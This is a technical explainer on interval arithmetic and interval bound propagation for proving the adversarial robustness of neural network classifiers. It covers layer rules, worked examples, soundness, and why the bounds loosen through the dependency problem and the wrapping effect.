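# Interval arithmetic and interval bound propagation through neural networks

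## What is an interval bound, and what can it prove about a neural network?

Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If a room is between 4.9 and 5.1 metres long and between 2.9 and 3.1 metres wide, its floor area is between 14.21 and 15.81 square metres, so 16 square metres of carpet is enough whatever the exact measurements are. Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the same idea to a neural network. It starts with a range of possible inputs, calculates a lower and an upper bound for every number the network computes, and ends with a range for each output. Researchers use it to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer, and since 2018 they have also used it to train networks for which such proofs succeed.

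### The property to prove

Most of this work concerns feed-forward classifiers. Such a network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a sequence of layers, each taking only the previous layer's output as input. An affine layer multiplies its input vector z by a fixed matrix of weights W and adds a fixed vector b, giving Wz + b. Convolutions, the usual layers for images, are affine layers in which many weights repeat and most are zero. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer replaces each negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so ReLU(v) = max(0, v). The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's label is the class with the highest score.

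Since 2013 researchers have known that image classifiers with excellent test results can change their label after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. To state the problem exactly, take an image x with correct label y and a perturbation radius, epsilon, which is the largest change allowed in each coordinate. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.1 lets every pixel move up or down by a tenth of the scale, independently of its neighbours. The allowed inputs are all x′ with

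|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ epsilon for every coordinate i.

The network is robust at x if it gives the label y to every one of them. A more convenient form uses margins. The margin against a rival class j is the score of the correct class minus the score of j:

marginⱼ(x′) = score_y(x′) − scoreⱼ(x′).

If every margin stays above zero throughout the allowed set, no rival can win. The optimization problem is therefore to find the lowest value each margin can take over that set. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) poses the same problem with the signs reversed.

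*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls this property local because it covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen input. Global properties would give stronger guarantees, but they are hard even to state for images because a single pixel has no meaning by itself.

Nobody can check even this modest claim by trying the inputs one at a time. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) considered a picture of a handwritten 8 in which only the 84 brightest pixels may vary, and only upwards. They calculated that 64-bit numbers allow more than 10^1154 such pictures. A more targeted search can fail to find an input that the network misreads, even when one exists. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the allowed set and repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases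 the network's error. Gowal and colleagues tried it on another 8, with epsilon at 0.1, and 200 steps from each of 10 starting points found no image that the network misread. An exhaustive search then found an allowed image that the network labelled a 2.

### What a bound settles

An interval is a lower and an upper bound on one number. Its centre is its midpoint, and its radius is half its width. A box is one interval per coordinate, so the set of allowed inputs is already a box, with centre x and radius epsilon in every coordinate. After a few layers, the values the network can reach form a complicated shape, and IBP encloses that shape in a new box after each layer (the next section gives the rules). A set that contains the true set and is easier to compute with is called a relaxation. The bounds are sound if they contain every value the network can produce on the allowed inputs.

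Suppose the calculation shows that the correct class scores between 4 and 5 and a rival scores between 1 and 3. Then the correct class beats this rival by at least 4 − 3 = 1 for every allowed input. If the lower bound on this margin is positive for every rival, the label is certified.

Now suppose the correct class's score is between 2 and 5, and the rival's is still between 1 and 3. The lower bound on the margin is 2 − 3 = −1, which doesn't settle whether the correct class always wins. The network may score the rival higher on some allowed input. Or the correct class may drop to 2 only on inputs where the rival scores 1, so that scores of 2 and 3 never occur together.

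Gehr and colleagues give an example that is easy to check by hand. The function sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂), and the four inputs are (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The first output takes the values −1, 1, −1 and 2, so it never falls below −2. The smallest box around the inputs has x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3. Those ranges alone give a lower bound of 2·0 − 3 = −3, which is too low to prove that the output stays at or above −2. The function reaches −3 at the corner (0, 3), which is in the box but is not one of the inputs. A zonotope (roughly, a box that may lean and have extra pairs of parallel sides) fits the same points more closely and gives a lower bound of exactly −2, which proves the claim.

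In the robustness question the inputs fill a box, so spurious corners appear only later, inside the network. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows a small ReLU network with one input and one output, where the sign of the output is the label. The network is robust, but interval propagation returns the same output interval, [−1, 1], for each of the input intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. This output interval contains both signs, so it leaves the label undecided.

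A failed interval proof is not evidence that a bad input exists. Patrick Cousot's introduction *Abstract Interpretation* uses the ordinary term "false alarm" for when an analyser reports a possible violation that occurs in no execution. False alarms are normal on networks trained without verification in mind. Mirman and colleagues remark that only a small percentage of the images that attacks fail to break can be verified.

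IBP is therefore an incomplete method. A yes proves the property, but a no leaves open whether it holds. A complete verifier, also called an exact verifier, will prove the property or produce a counterexample, given enough time. For feed-forward ReLU networks, Singh and colleagues note that the problem is decidable but NP-complete. In the worst case, a complete verifier must enumerate a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Both kinds of verifier can be sound, but an incomplete one may fail to prove some true properties.

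### Accuracy and training

Natural accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the network is also proven to give the correct label throughout the perturbation box. Verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is a better target than robustness alone, because a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless.

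Certified accuracy also depends on the verification method. Gowal and colleagues, for example, ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, tried a faster relaxation if the time ran out, and counted the image as a failure if that also failed to prove robustness. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of inputs on which the network is both correct and robust, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

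Adversarial training searches for perturbations that cause errors, usually with PGD, and trains the network to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. The resulting network tends to resist attacks, but its robustness is unproven and often hard to verify afterwards. Certified training includes the verifier's own calculation in the training loss, which moves the weights towards values for which verification succeeds. According to Singh and colleagues, this can significantly reduce natural accuracy when the bounds are imprecise.

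### Where the idea came from

Archimedes calculated that π lies between 223/71 and 22/7, and Rosalind Cicely Young published rules for calculating with ranges in 1931. The modern subject dates from Ramon Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. Moore wanted computers to track errors from rounding and imprecise measurements by carrying a guaranteed range through the calculation, alongside or in place of each number.

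The second ancestor is abstract interpretation, a theory of computer programs. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) offered it as a single framework for analyses that had seemed unrelated. The analysis runs a program on sets of values instead of on individual values. Arbitrary sets are impossible to store, so the analyst picks a family of manageable shapes, called the abstract domain. For each operation f in the program, the analyst then writes a version f# that takes a shape S to another shape containing everything f could produce from S. This containment, f(S) ⊆ f#(S), is called soundness, and if every step is sound, the whole run is sound. Much of the 1977 theory deals with loops, which a feed-forward network does not have, so one pass through the layers is enough. The simplest useful domain for numbers is the box, which stores two numbers per coordinate and records nothing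 about how coordinates depend on one another. Richer shapes record this dependence and fit more tightly. In the four-point example above, the box contains 9 points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope 7, and a general polygon 5. Richer shapes also take more computation. Gehr and colleagues left general polyhedra out of their experiments because the analysis took several days on their smallest networks.

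Researchers began applying intervals to neural networks in the 1990s. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun (1994) sought to turn a trained network into readable if-then rules that were provably true of the network. His method attaches a "validity interval" to each unit. To test the rule "every input in this box belongs to class C", it assumes that some input in the box yields an output outside C, then tightens the intervals forwards and backwards through the layers by linear programming. If the intervals become contradictory, no such input exists and the rule holds. Thrun grew rules by starting from a single input and enlarging the box as long as the proof still succeeded, much as a robustness verifier searches for the largest epsilon it can certify.

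Thrun tested the method on a network that predicts where the tip of a five-jointed robot arm will be, to determine whether the arm would hit the table. One rule said that the arm is safe whenever the second joint angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, and it covered 17.1% of all configurations. Later rules were much less general. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space on average, and 10,000 covered 84.4%, because the boxes had to be tiny near the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations. Thrun also recognized a weakness that recurs throughout this subject: treating the layers one at a time makes the intervals wider than necessary, so the method can miss correct rules.

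Pulina and Tacchella explicitly introduced abstract interpretation, with intervals as the domain, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). They believed they were the first to investigate formal verification of this kind of machine learning, and the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) dates practical verification from their paper. That seems fair for verification as a research programme, though Thrun's rules were already proofs about a network's behaviour on infinitely many inputs.

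Pulina and Tacchella's network also modelled a robot arm. It had three hidden neurons and used six joint angles to predict the position of the arm's tip along one axis. Every training example lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and they wanted to know whether every prediction would too. They covered the curve of each neuron's activation function with small boxes and gave the result to a constraint solver. If the solver reported a violation, they ran the real network on that input. If it was a false alarm, they shrank the boxes and tried again, and if it was real, they stopped. They proved that the output stays within ±0.575 metres. For ±0.55 they found a real violation, so the network can predict a position about 20 centimetres outside the range of the training data, even though its typical estimated error was 2.4 centimetres. Making the boxes a hundred times narrower increased the time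 for one check from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours.

The AI2 verifier of Gehr and colleagues extended verification to networks of realistic size, including convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. It pushes a shape through the layers once, without any search. The user can choose the shape, so boxes can be compared directly with the alternatives. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, the team tested 60 robustness properties, covering six ranges of allowed brightening for each of ten images. AI2 proved 11 of them with boxes, 43 with zonotopes, and 45 with sets of up to 64 zonotopes. At least 34 of the 49 properties left unproved with boxes are therefore true. Reluplex, a complete verifier from the same period, proved none of the 60 when given an hour for each, although it did find counterexamples to some.

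Gehr and colleagues trained a classifier in the usual way, for accuracy alone. Interval bounds proved nothing about its robustness once pixels could brighten by more than 0.005.

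## How does a box pass through a network layer by layer?

At each layer, IBP computes a new box that contains every output the layer can produce from the old one. For most layers the smallest such box is easy to find, because the coordinates of a box vary independently. An output is largest when each input is at whichever end of its interval makes the output larger, and smallest when each input is at the opposite end.

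### Affine layers and activations

Suppose one output of an affine layer is 2z₁ − 3z₂ + 1, with z₁ between 0 and 2 and z₂ between 1 and 3. The output is largest when z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, which gives 2, and smallest when z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 3, which gives −8. The maximum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight.

For a whole layer Wz + b, let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix W with its positive entries set to zero. If l and u are the lists of lower and upper bounds on the inputs, then

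new upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

new lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b.

The rule becomes simpler with centres and radii. Let c be the centre of the input box and r its radius, so that u = c + r and l = c − r. Adding W⁺ and W⁻ gives W, and subtracting W⁻ from W⁺ gives |W|, the matrix of absolute values. The upper bound is therefore

W⁺(c + r) + W⁻(c − r) + b = (Wc + b) + |W|r,

and the same steps give a lower bound of (Wc + b) − |W|r. So the new centre is Wc + b, which is just the layer applied to the old centre, and the new radius is |W|r. In the example, the centre is 2·1 − 3·2 + 1 = −3 and the radius is 2·1 + 3·1 = 5, which again gives [−8, 2].

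*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) derives both forms and shows that they agree. Gowal and colleagues prefer centres and radii for affine layers because this form takes two matrix multiplications instead of four. It also makes it easy to see that the constant b moves the box without widening it, and that weights of −3 and 3 widen the box equally.

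An activation function acts on each coordinate separately. If it is increasing, as ReLU and the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions are, the smallest input gives the smallest output and the largest input the largest output. The rule is to apply the function to both ends of the interval. For ReLU there are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is on for every allowed input and the interval stays as it is.
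- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is off for every allowed input and the interval becomes [0, 0].
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU may be on or off, and the interval becomes [0, u]. This is an unstable ReLU.

The affine rule needs the centre and radius, and the activation rule needs the two ends, so an implementation converts between the two forms. Gowal and colleagues judge the small overhead worthwhile because affine layers account for most of the computation.

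### A worked example

These two rules are enough for a small network with inputs x₁ and x₂. It computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂),

m = 3 − a₁ − a₂,

where m is the margin of the correct class over its only rival. The original input is (0, 0), where m = 3. Let both inputs range over [−1, 1], so epsilon is 1.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
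| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| z₁ and z₂ | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| a₁ and a₂ | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| m | 1 | 2 | [−1, 3] |

Both ReLUs are unstable. The lower bound on the margin is −1, so IBP cannot certify the label.

The network is small enough to work out the true range by hand. If both ReLUs are on, a₁ + a₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If both are off, the sum is 0. The margin's true range is therefore [1, 3], so the label is safe. IBP's bound of −1 would require a₁ and a₂ to both equal 2 for the same input, but then x₂ would have to be both 1 and −1.

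The same calculation works for any epsilon. The intervals for z₁ and z₂ are [−2 epsilon, 2 epsilon], those for a₁ and a₂ are [0, 2 epsilon], and so

IBP's lower bound on m = 3 − 4 epsilon,

true minimum of m = 3 − 2 epsilon.

IBP certifies the label at every radius below 0.75, but the label is safe at every radius below 1.5. IBP's failures to certify radii from 0.75 up to 1.5 are therefore false alarms.

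*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a similar case, also with two inputs in [−1, 1]. In its example network, the correct class always scores at least 0.3 higher than any other, but IBP's lower bound on this margin is −0.6.

### Folding the last layer into the margin

Subtracting the rival class's upper bound from the correct class's lower bound gives a bound on the margin, but a better method takes almost no extra computation.

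Many pairs of scores have the margin m = 3 − a₁ − a₂. Suppose the last layer of the example network computes

score of the correct class = 3 + a₁,

score of the rival = 2a₁ + a₂.

With a₁ and a₂ in [0, 2], the correct class scores between 3 and 5 and the rival between 0 and 6. Subtracting the rival's upper bound from the correct class's lower bound gives 3 − 6 = −3. But this calculation sets a₁ to 0 in one score and to 2 in the other, although it is the same neuron. Subtracting the formulas before substituting intervals gives 3 − a₁ − a₂, whose lower bound is −1. Separate bounds certify the label only for epsilon below 0.5, while the combined formula certifies it for epsilon below 0.75.

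Gowal and colleagues call this step elision of the last layer. The last layer and the subtraction are both affine, so they combine into a single affine function of the last hidden layer. For each rival class j, the weights of this function are the row for the correct class y minus the row for j, and its constant is the constant for y minus the constant for j. We then apply the affine rule once.

Suppose a hidden neuron has radius r, weight p in the correct class's score and weight q in the rival's. Bounding the two scores separately adds (|p| + |q|)r to the radius of the margin's interval, whereas the combined formula adds only |p − q|r. The two bounds are equal if p and q have opposite signs or either is zero. If they have the same sign, combining reduces the radius by 2r times the smaller of |p| and |q|. In the example, a₁ has weights 1 and 2 and radius 1, so the reduction is 2, the difference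 between −3 and −1.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a verification tool that adds the property to be checked as one more affine layer after the scores. In a plain interval pass, this extra layer would not tighten the bounds, because its weights of 1 and −1 would be applied to score intervals that are already too wide. Tightening the bounds requires multiplying the extra layer's matrix by the matrix that produces the scores before taking absolute values. Luna's tighter analysis, CROWN, does this automatically because it works backwards from the output and multiplies the matrices as it goes.

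Gowal and colleagues measured how elision affects training by comparing the median verified error over ten training runs on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with epsilon at 0.4. For their smallest network, elision reduced the error from 30.09% to 26.21% with a loss function used in earlier work, and from 25.67% to 24.94% with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For their largest network with cross-entropy, it reduced the error only from 16.39% to 16.33%. They computed all of these errors with elision, even for networks trained without it, so the differences come from its effect on training. They attribute the smaller improvement to larger networks having enough capacity to adapt to the looser bound.

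Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) still use the untightened formula in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, where they define the margin in their interval loss as the correct class's lower bound minus the rival class's upper bound.

### Rules for other layers

Several common layers are affine, so the same centre and radius rules apply. A convolution layer applies the ordinary convolution to the centre, and the same convolution with absolute weights and no added constant to the radius. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of values with their mean, has only positive weights, so it averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately.

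At test time, batch normalization rescales each value v using a fixed mean and variance stored during training. The layer computes s(v − mean) + t for constants s and t, so a centre c becomes s(c − mean) + t and a radius r becomes |s|r. LeCates and Wu therefore list batch normalization among the linear layers. Merging it with the affine layer before it saves a step but doesn't tighten the bounds, because each batch normalization output depends on only one input and nothing can cancel.

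During training, the mean and variance usually come from the current batch of examples, so they change with the inputs and the fixed rule no longer applies. *SHIELD* (2025), a defence for networks that learn incrementally, works around this by computing a single mean and variance from all the lower and upper bounds in a batch and using them to normalize both sets of bounds.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in a patch. Raising an input never lowers the maximum, so the new lower end is the largest of the lower ends and the new upper end is the largest of the upper ends. For inputs in [0, 3] and [1, 2], the result is [1, 3]. Average pooling doesn't give tighter bounds in general, though *SHIELD* recommends it for interval analysis on the grounds that its bounds are often tighter and more stable. If all the input intervals have the same width, both kinds of pooling return an interval of that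 width. For inputs in [0, 1] and [5, 5], max pooling returns the single value 5, while average pooling returns an interval of width 0.5.

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Each output rises with its own score and falls with the others, so Jia and colleagues get an output's upper bound by setting its own score to the upper end of its interval and all other scores to their lower ends. With two scores, both in [0, 1], each output lies between about 0.27 and 0.73.

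A residual connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Adding two intervals means adding their centres and their radii. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) states its box rule for addition in this form. The rule is sound, but the resulting interval can be much wider than necessary because the rule does not account for both terms depending on the same input. If x lies in [−1, 1] and the later layer returns −x, the true sum is always 0, but the rule gives [−2, 2].

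Some networks also multiply two computed values, as in the gates of LSTMs, which read a text word by word, and in attention scores, which compare words with each other. With one factor fixed, a product is linear in the other, so its extremes lie at the end points of the intervals. Jia and colleagues therefore compute the four products of the end points and keep the smallest and the largest. For [−1, 2] times [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. To bound a dot product, they add the intervals of its individual products. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) applies interval multiplication, together with the split into positive and negative weights, to networks that multiply linear functions of their inputs.

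If the activation is decreasing instead of increasing, the two ends swap places. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the method also extends to activations with a limited number of peaks and valleys. The bounds are then the smallest and largest values of the function at the two ends and at every turning point between them. For example, the SiLU activation, which multiplies v by the sigmoid of v, has a valley of about −0.28 near v = −1.28. On the interval [−3, 0], its values at the ends are about −0.14 and 0. Using only the ends would give [−0.14, 0], which leaves out lower values that the activation produces between them. Including the valley gives the correct interval, [−0.28, 0].

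Another option is to multiply the interval for v by the interval for its sigmoid, since SiLU is the product of the two. That gives [−1.5, 0], which is sound but about five times as wide. As with the last layer, bounding a whole operation at once often gives a tighter interval than combining bounds on its parts.

### The whole procedure, and why it is sound

For a classifier that ends in an affine layer, with input x, correct label y and perturbation radius epsilon, the procedure is:

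1. Set the lower bounds to x − epsilon and the upper bounds to x + epsilon. If the inputs have natural limits, such as brightness between 0 and 1, cut the intervals off there.
2. Go through the layers in order, stopping before the last affine layer. At an affine layer, replace c with Wc + b and r with |W|r. At an increasing activation, apply the function to both ends. At any other layer, use its own rule.
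3. For each rival j, subtract row j of the last weight matrix from row y to get a row w, and subtract the matching constants to get a number d. The lower bound on the margin is w·c + d − |w|·r.
4. If every margin has a positive lower bound, certify the label. Otherwise the result is "undecided".

The starting box can also come from word substitutions instead of an epsilon. Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace any word of a film review with a similar word, which gives a median of 10³¹ versions per review. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, so they start from the smallest box that contains the lists for all the permitted words at each position, then pass it through the layers in the same way.

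The bounds are sound because each rule is sound. Let B₀ be the starting box and Bₖ the box that IBP computes after layer k. If a value v lies in Bₖ₋₁, the output of layer k on v lies in Bₖ, because every rule above gives either the exact minimum and maximum of each output or wider bounds.

For every allowed input x′ and every layer k up to the last hidden one, the network's value after layer k lies in Bₖ. This follows by induction. Before any layer has run, the value is x′ itself, which lies in B₀ by construction. If the value after layer k − 1 lies in Bₖ₋₁, then the value after layer k lies in Bₖ, because the rule for layer k is sound. Each margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer's values, so the affine rule gives a true lower bound on it. If this bound is positive for every rival, no allowed input can change the label.

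Networks with residual connections branch and rejoin, so their layers don't form a single chain. The argument still works if IBP visits each operation only after all the operations that feed into it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves soundness for such networks by induction in this order, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Sound bounds may still not be useful, and the paper's IBP implementation proved none of 30 verification problems for MNIST digit classifiers. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and LeCates and Wu note that their tool's guarantees, like those of other leading verifiers, hold only up to rounding error.

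When the starting box shrinks, every later box stays within its old limits. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) calls this property inclusion monotonicity and proves it for interval calculations on a broad class of networks. So if IBP certifies a label at one radius, it also certifies it at every smaller radius. A user can therefore find the largest radius that IBP can certify by binary search, trying a larger radius after each success and a smaller one after each failure. In the worked example, this search converges to 0.75.

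## Why do interval bounds come out too wide?

In the worked example, the label stays the same under perturbations twice as large as IBP can certify. The affine rule and the ReLU rule each return the smallest box that contains the layer's outputs. The bounds become too wide when the rules are applied in sequence, because a box gives the range of each number but not which values occur together. Specialists in interval arithmetic distinguish two forms of this loss of information, the dependency problem and the wrapping effect.

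### The dependency problem

Let x lie in [0, 1]. The difference x − x is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. As with the residual connection, the rule treats two copies of one number as independent. This can make the bounds too wide whenever a variable occurs more than once in a formula.

The result of interval arithmetic depends on how we write the formula. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives the example x/(1 + x) for x in [1, 2]. Dividing [1, 2] by [2, 3] gives [1/3, 1], but the true range is only [1/2, 2/3]. The equivalent formula 1 − 1/(1 + x) contains x only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range.

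Neural networks rarely allow such a rewriting, because after the first affine layer nearly every neuron depends on nearly every input. As a single formula, the worked example is

m = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and both inputs occur twice. The conflict behind IBP's loose bound comes from x₂ alone, which would have to be 1 in one term and −1 in the other.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a toy network that steers an aircraft away from an intruder. The distance x lies in [4, 6] and the approach angle y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the steering angle is the first minus the second. Both neurons are always positive, so their ReLUs change nothing. Their intervals are [11, 27] and [5, 11], and subtracting them gives [0, 22]. But the steering angle simplifies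 to x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16]. The network therefore meets a requirement that the angle never exceed 20, but plain intervals can't prove it because their upper bound is 22.

### The wrapping effect

The sides of a box are parallel to the axes, but the set of values a calculation can reach usually has some other shape, so the smallest box around that set includes extra points. Ramon Moore observed this wrapping effect in 1965. If a square with half-width 1, centred at the origin, is rotated by 45 degrees, its corners lie on the axes at a distance of √2 from the origin. The smallest box around it therefore has half-width √2 and twice the area. Neher and colleagues point out that dependency does not cause this excess. Each output coordinate uses each input once, so its interval is exact. The extra area is all in the corners of the new box, which contain combinations of output values that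 no input produces.

A second rotation by 45 degrees turns the true set back into an upright square with radius 1, but the calculation rotates the enlarged square and gets a radius of 2. After eight rotations the set has made a full turn and is back where it began, but the computed radius is (√2)⁸ = 16. After ten full turns, the computed radius is more than a trillion times too large. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, uses this example to show that the excess can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

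Similarly, the first layer of the worked example maps the input square to a diamond of area 8 with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). IBP encloses the diamond in a square of area 16. No input reaches that square's corner at (2, 2), but IBP includes it, which produces the false bound of −1.

Dependency and wrapping are hard to separate in a layered network. Wrapping at one layer discards the relation between two neurons, and the next layer then combines them as if they were independent. The two problems still have different remedies. Rewriting a formula can remove a dependency, but reducing wrapping requires using a shape other than a box or boxing fewer intermediate results.

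### Recurrent networks and control loops

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state with the same weights at every step. IBP puts a new box around the state at each update, as in the rotation example. Suppose the state is two numbers, and each update rotates it by 45 degrees about the point (10, 10) and then applies a ReLU. If we know each starting number to within 0.1, every ReLU stays on for the next eight steps. The true radius after those steps is 0.1 again, but IBP computes 1.6.

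The computed box can grow even when the system is stable, as Kühn stresses. If each update also moves the state a fifth of the way towards (10, 10), the true radius after eight steps is about 0.017, but IBP's is 0.27. The box grows even though the true set shrinks, because each step multiplies the box's radius by 0.8 · √2, or about 1.13.

Kühn addresses this with zonotopes, which are sums of line segments. A linear map turns one zonotope into another, so a rotation adds no excess. But each step of a nonlinear system adds new segments to cover its error, and the computation needed for n steps grows with n². Kühn therefore replaces small groups of segments with boxes and keeps m segments per dimension. For systems that amplify small differences only up to a limit, the excess then grows no faster than exp(c·n^(1/m)) for some constant c. Time per step and storage are proportional to m, and Kühn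 suggests values of m between 3 and 15.

Controllers have the same difficulty, with dependency added. A controller reads the state of a machine and outputs a control signal, which changes the state it reads next. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, work through a case with two state variables and a linear controller:

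rate of change of x₁ = −2x₁ + x₂

rate of change of x₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u

control signal u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

This system settles at the origin even with the controller switched off, and the controller makes it settle faster. The task is to find a box around the origin that the state never leaves.

Suppose the box allows x₂ between −s and s. At the point (0, s) on its upper side, the controller outputs −3s, so x₂ falls at a rate of 5s. An analysis that keeps only the controller's output range over the whole box must also allow for u = 3s, the output at (0, −s). With that input, x₂ would rise at a rate of s and leave the box. The same is true of every box, so this analysis finds no box that the state is guaranteed to stay inside, although the system is stable with or without the controller.

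Bounding the controller separately on each side of the box does better, certifying boxes whose width in x₁ is between 0.5 and 1.25 times their width in x₂. Substituting the controller's formula into the equations before taking bounds raises the upper limit to 2.5. This improvement comes from one cancellation. In the rate of change of x₂, x₁ has a direct weight of 1 and a weight of −3 through the controller. These sum to −2, but bounding the two terms separately adds their magnitudes, giving 1 + 3 = 4.

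A neural controller has no such simple formula, so Jafarpour and colleagues substitute linear bounds from CROWN. The computation these bounds require grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. Even with the tightest possible interval function for the equations of motion, the resulting intervals may still be too wide, with an error that can be proportional to the initial uncertainty.

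Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, trained a controller together with a proof that nearby trajectories converge. Bounding their convergence condition directly gave needlessly wide results, which they attribute to poor handling of dependencies. They replaced it with a condition that requires 2ⁿ corner checks for n state variables, or 1,024 for their quadrotor model with ten. The graphics processor runs these checks in parallel. Training took less than ten minutes, not counting compilation.

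### How much precision a linear network loses

For networks made only of linear layers, Mao and colleagues calculate the loss exactly. Let W₁ to W_L be the weight matrices, and let epsilon stand for the list of input radii. The smallest possible output box and the IBP box have the same centre, and their radii are

optimal radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| epsilon

IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| epsilon.

The formulas differ only in when we take absolute values. Each entry of the product W_L ⋯ W₁ is the sum of the weights of all paths from one input to one output, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. In the optimal radius, paths with opposite signs cancel before we take the absolute value. In the IBP radius, we take the absolute value of every weight first, so nothing cancels.

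Without its ReLUs, the worked example computes m = 3 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 3 − 2x₁. The two paths from x₂ to m have weights −1 and 1, so they cancel. With epsilon at 1, the optimal radius is 2. IBP adds the absolute values of the weights on all four paths from the inputs and gets a radius of 4.

Mao and colleagues define tightness, written tau, as the optimal radius divided by the IBP radius. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its box is far too wide. Here tau is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 with the ReLUs in place, where the two radii are 1 and 2. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles both radii and leaves tau unchanged, so tightness measures lost precision rather than the width of the box.

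In a general ReLU network, the optimal box takes too much computation to find, and tightness varies from input to input. Mao and colleagues therefore use a local version. If no ReLU has an input of exactly zero, each one stays either on or off throughout a small enough box around the current input. Deleting the neurons that are off leaves a linear network, to which the formulas apply. The team checked this shortcut against exact calculations on a small convolutional network for MNIST. The relative error was at most 0.5% for perturbation radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

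### When interval bounds are exact

The path picture also shows when IBP is exact. The absolute value of a sum equals the sum of the absolute values only if no two terms have opposite signs. So for a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact on every input box if and only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have opposite signs. In the worked example, x₁ satisfies this condition because both its paths have weight −1, but x₂ violates it.

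A network without negative weights always satisfies the condition, but it can represent far fewer functions. A network with negative weights can also satisfy it, within limits. Any hidden neuron that connects two inputs to two outputs, with nonzero incoming weights p and q and nonzero outgoing weights r and s, creates four paths with weights rp, rq, sp and sq. Their product, (pqrs)², is positive, so an even number of them are negative. If IBP is exact, each overall weight from an input to an output has the same sign as its paths, so any three of the four overall signs determine the fourth.

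IBP cannot be exact for even a simple network that outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ if all its weights are nonzero, because three of its overall weights are positive and one is negative. Setting some weights to zero can make IBP exact by removing paths through the network. For example, IBP is exact if the first layer copies the inputs and the second computes the sum and the difference.

For d inputs and d outputs, with no zero weights, the signs in one row and one column of the overall matrix determine all the others. Only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can therefore be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. The condition for exact bounds becomes stricter with more layers, because it applies to every path through the network. Mao and colleagues see this restriction as an explanation for why networks lose accuracy when training pushes them towards exact interval bounds.

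### Tightness of random networks

Training usually starts from random weights, and for these the sign condition fails badly. Mao and colleagues consider a two-layer linear network whose weights are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero. If n is the hidden width, the average optimal radius divided by the average IBP radius is

tau(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. For large n this is close to √(π/(2n)).

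| Hidden width | Tightness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.056 |

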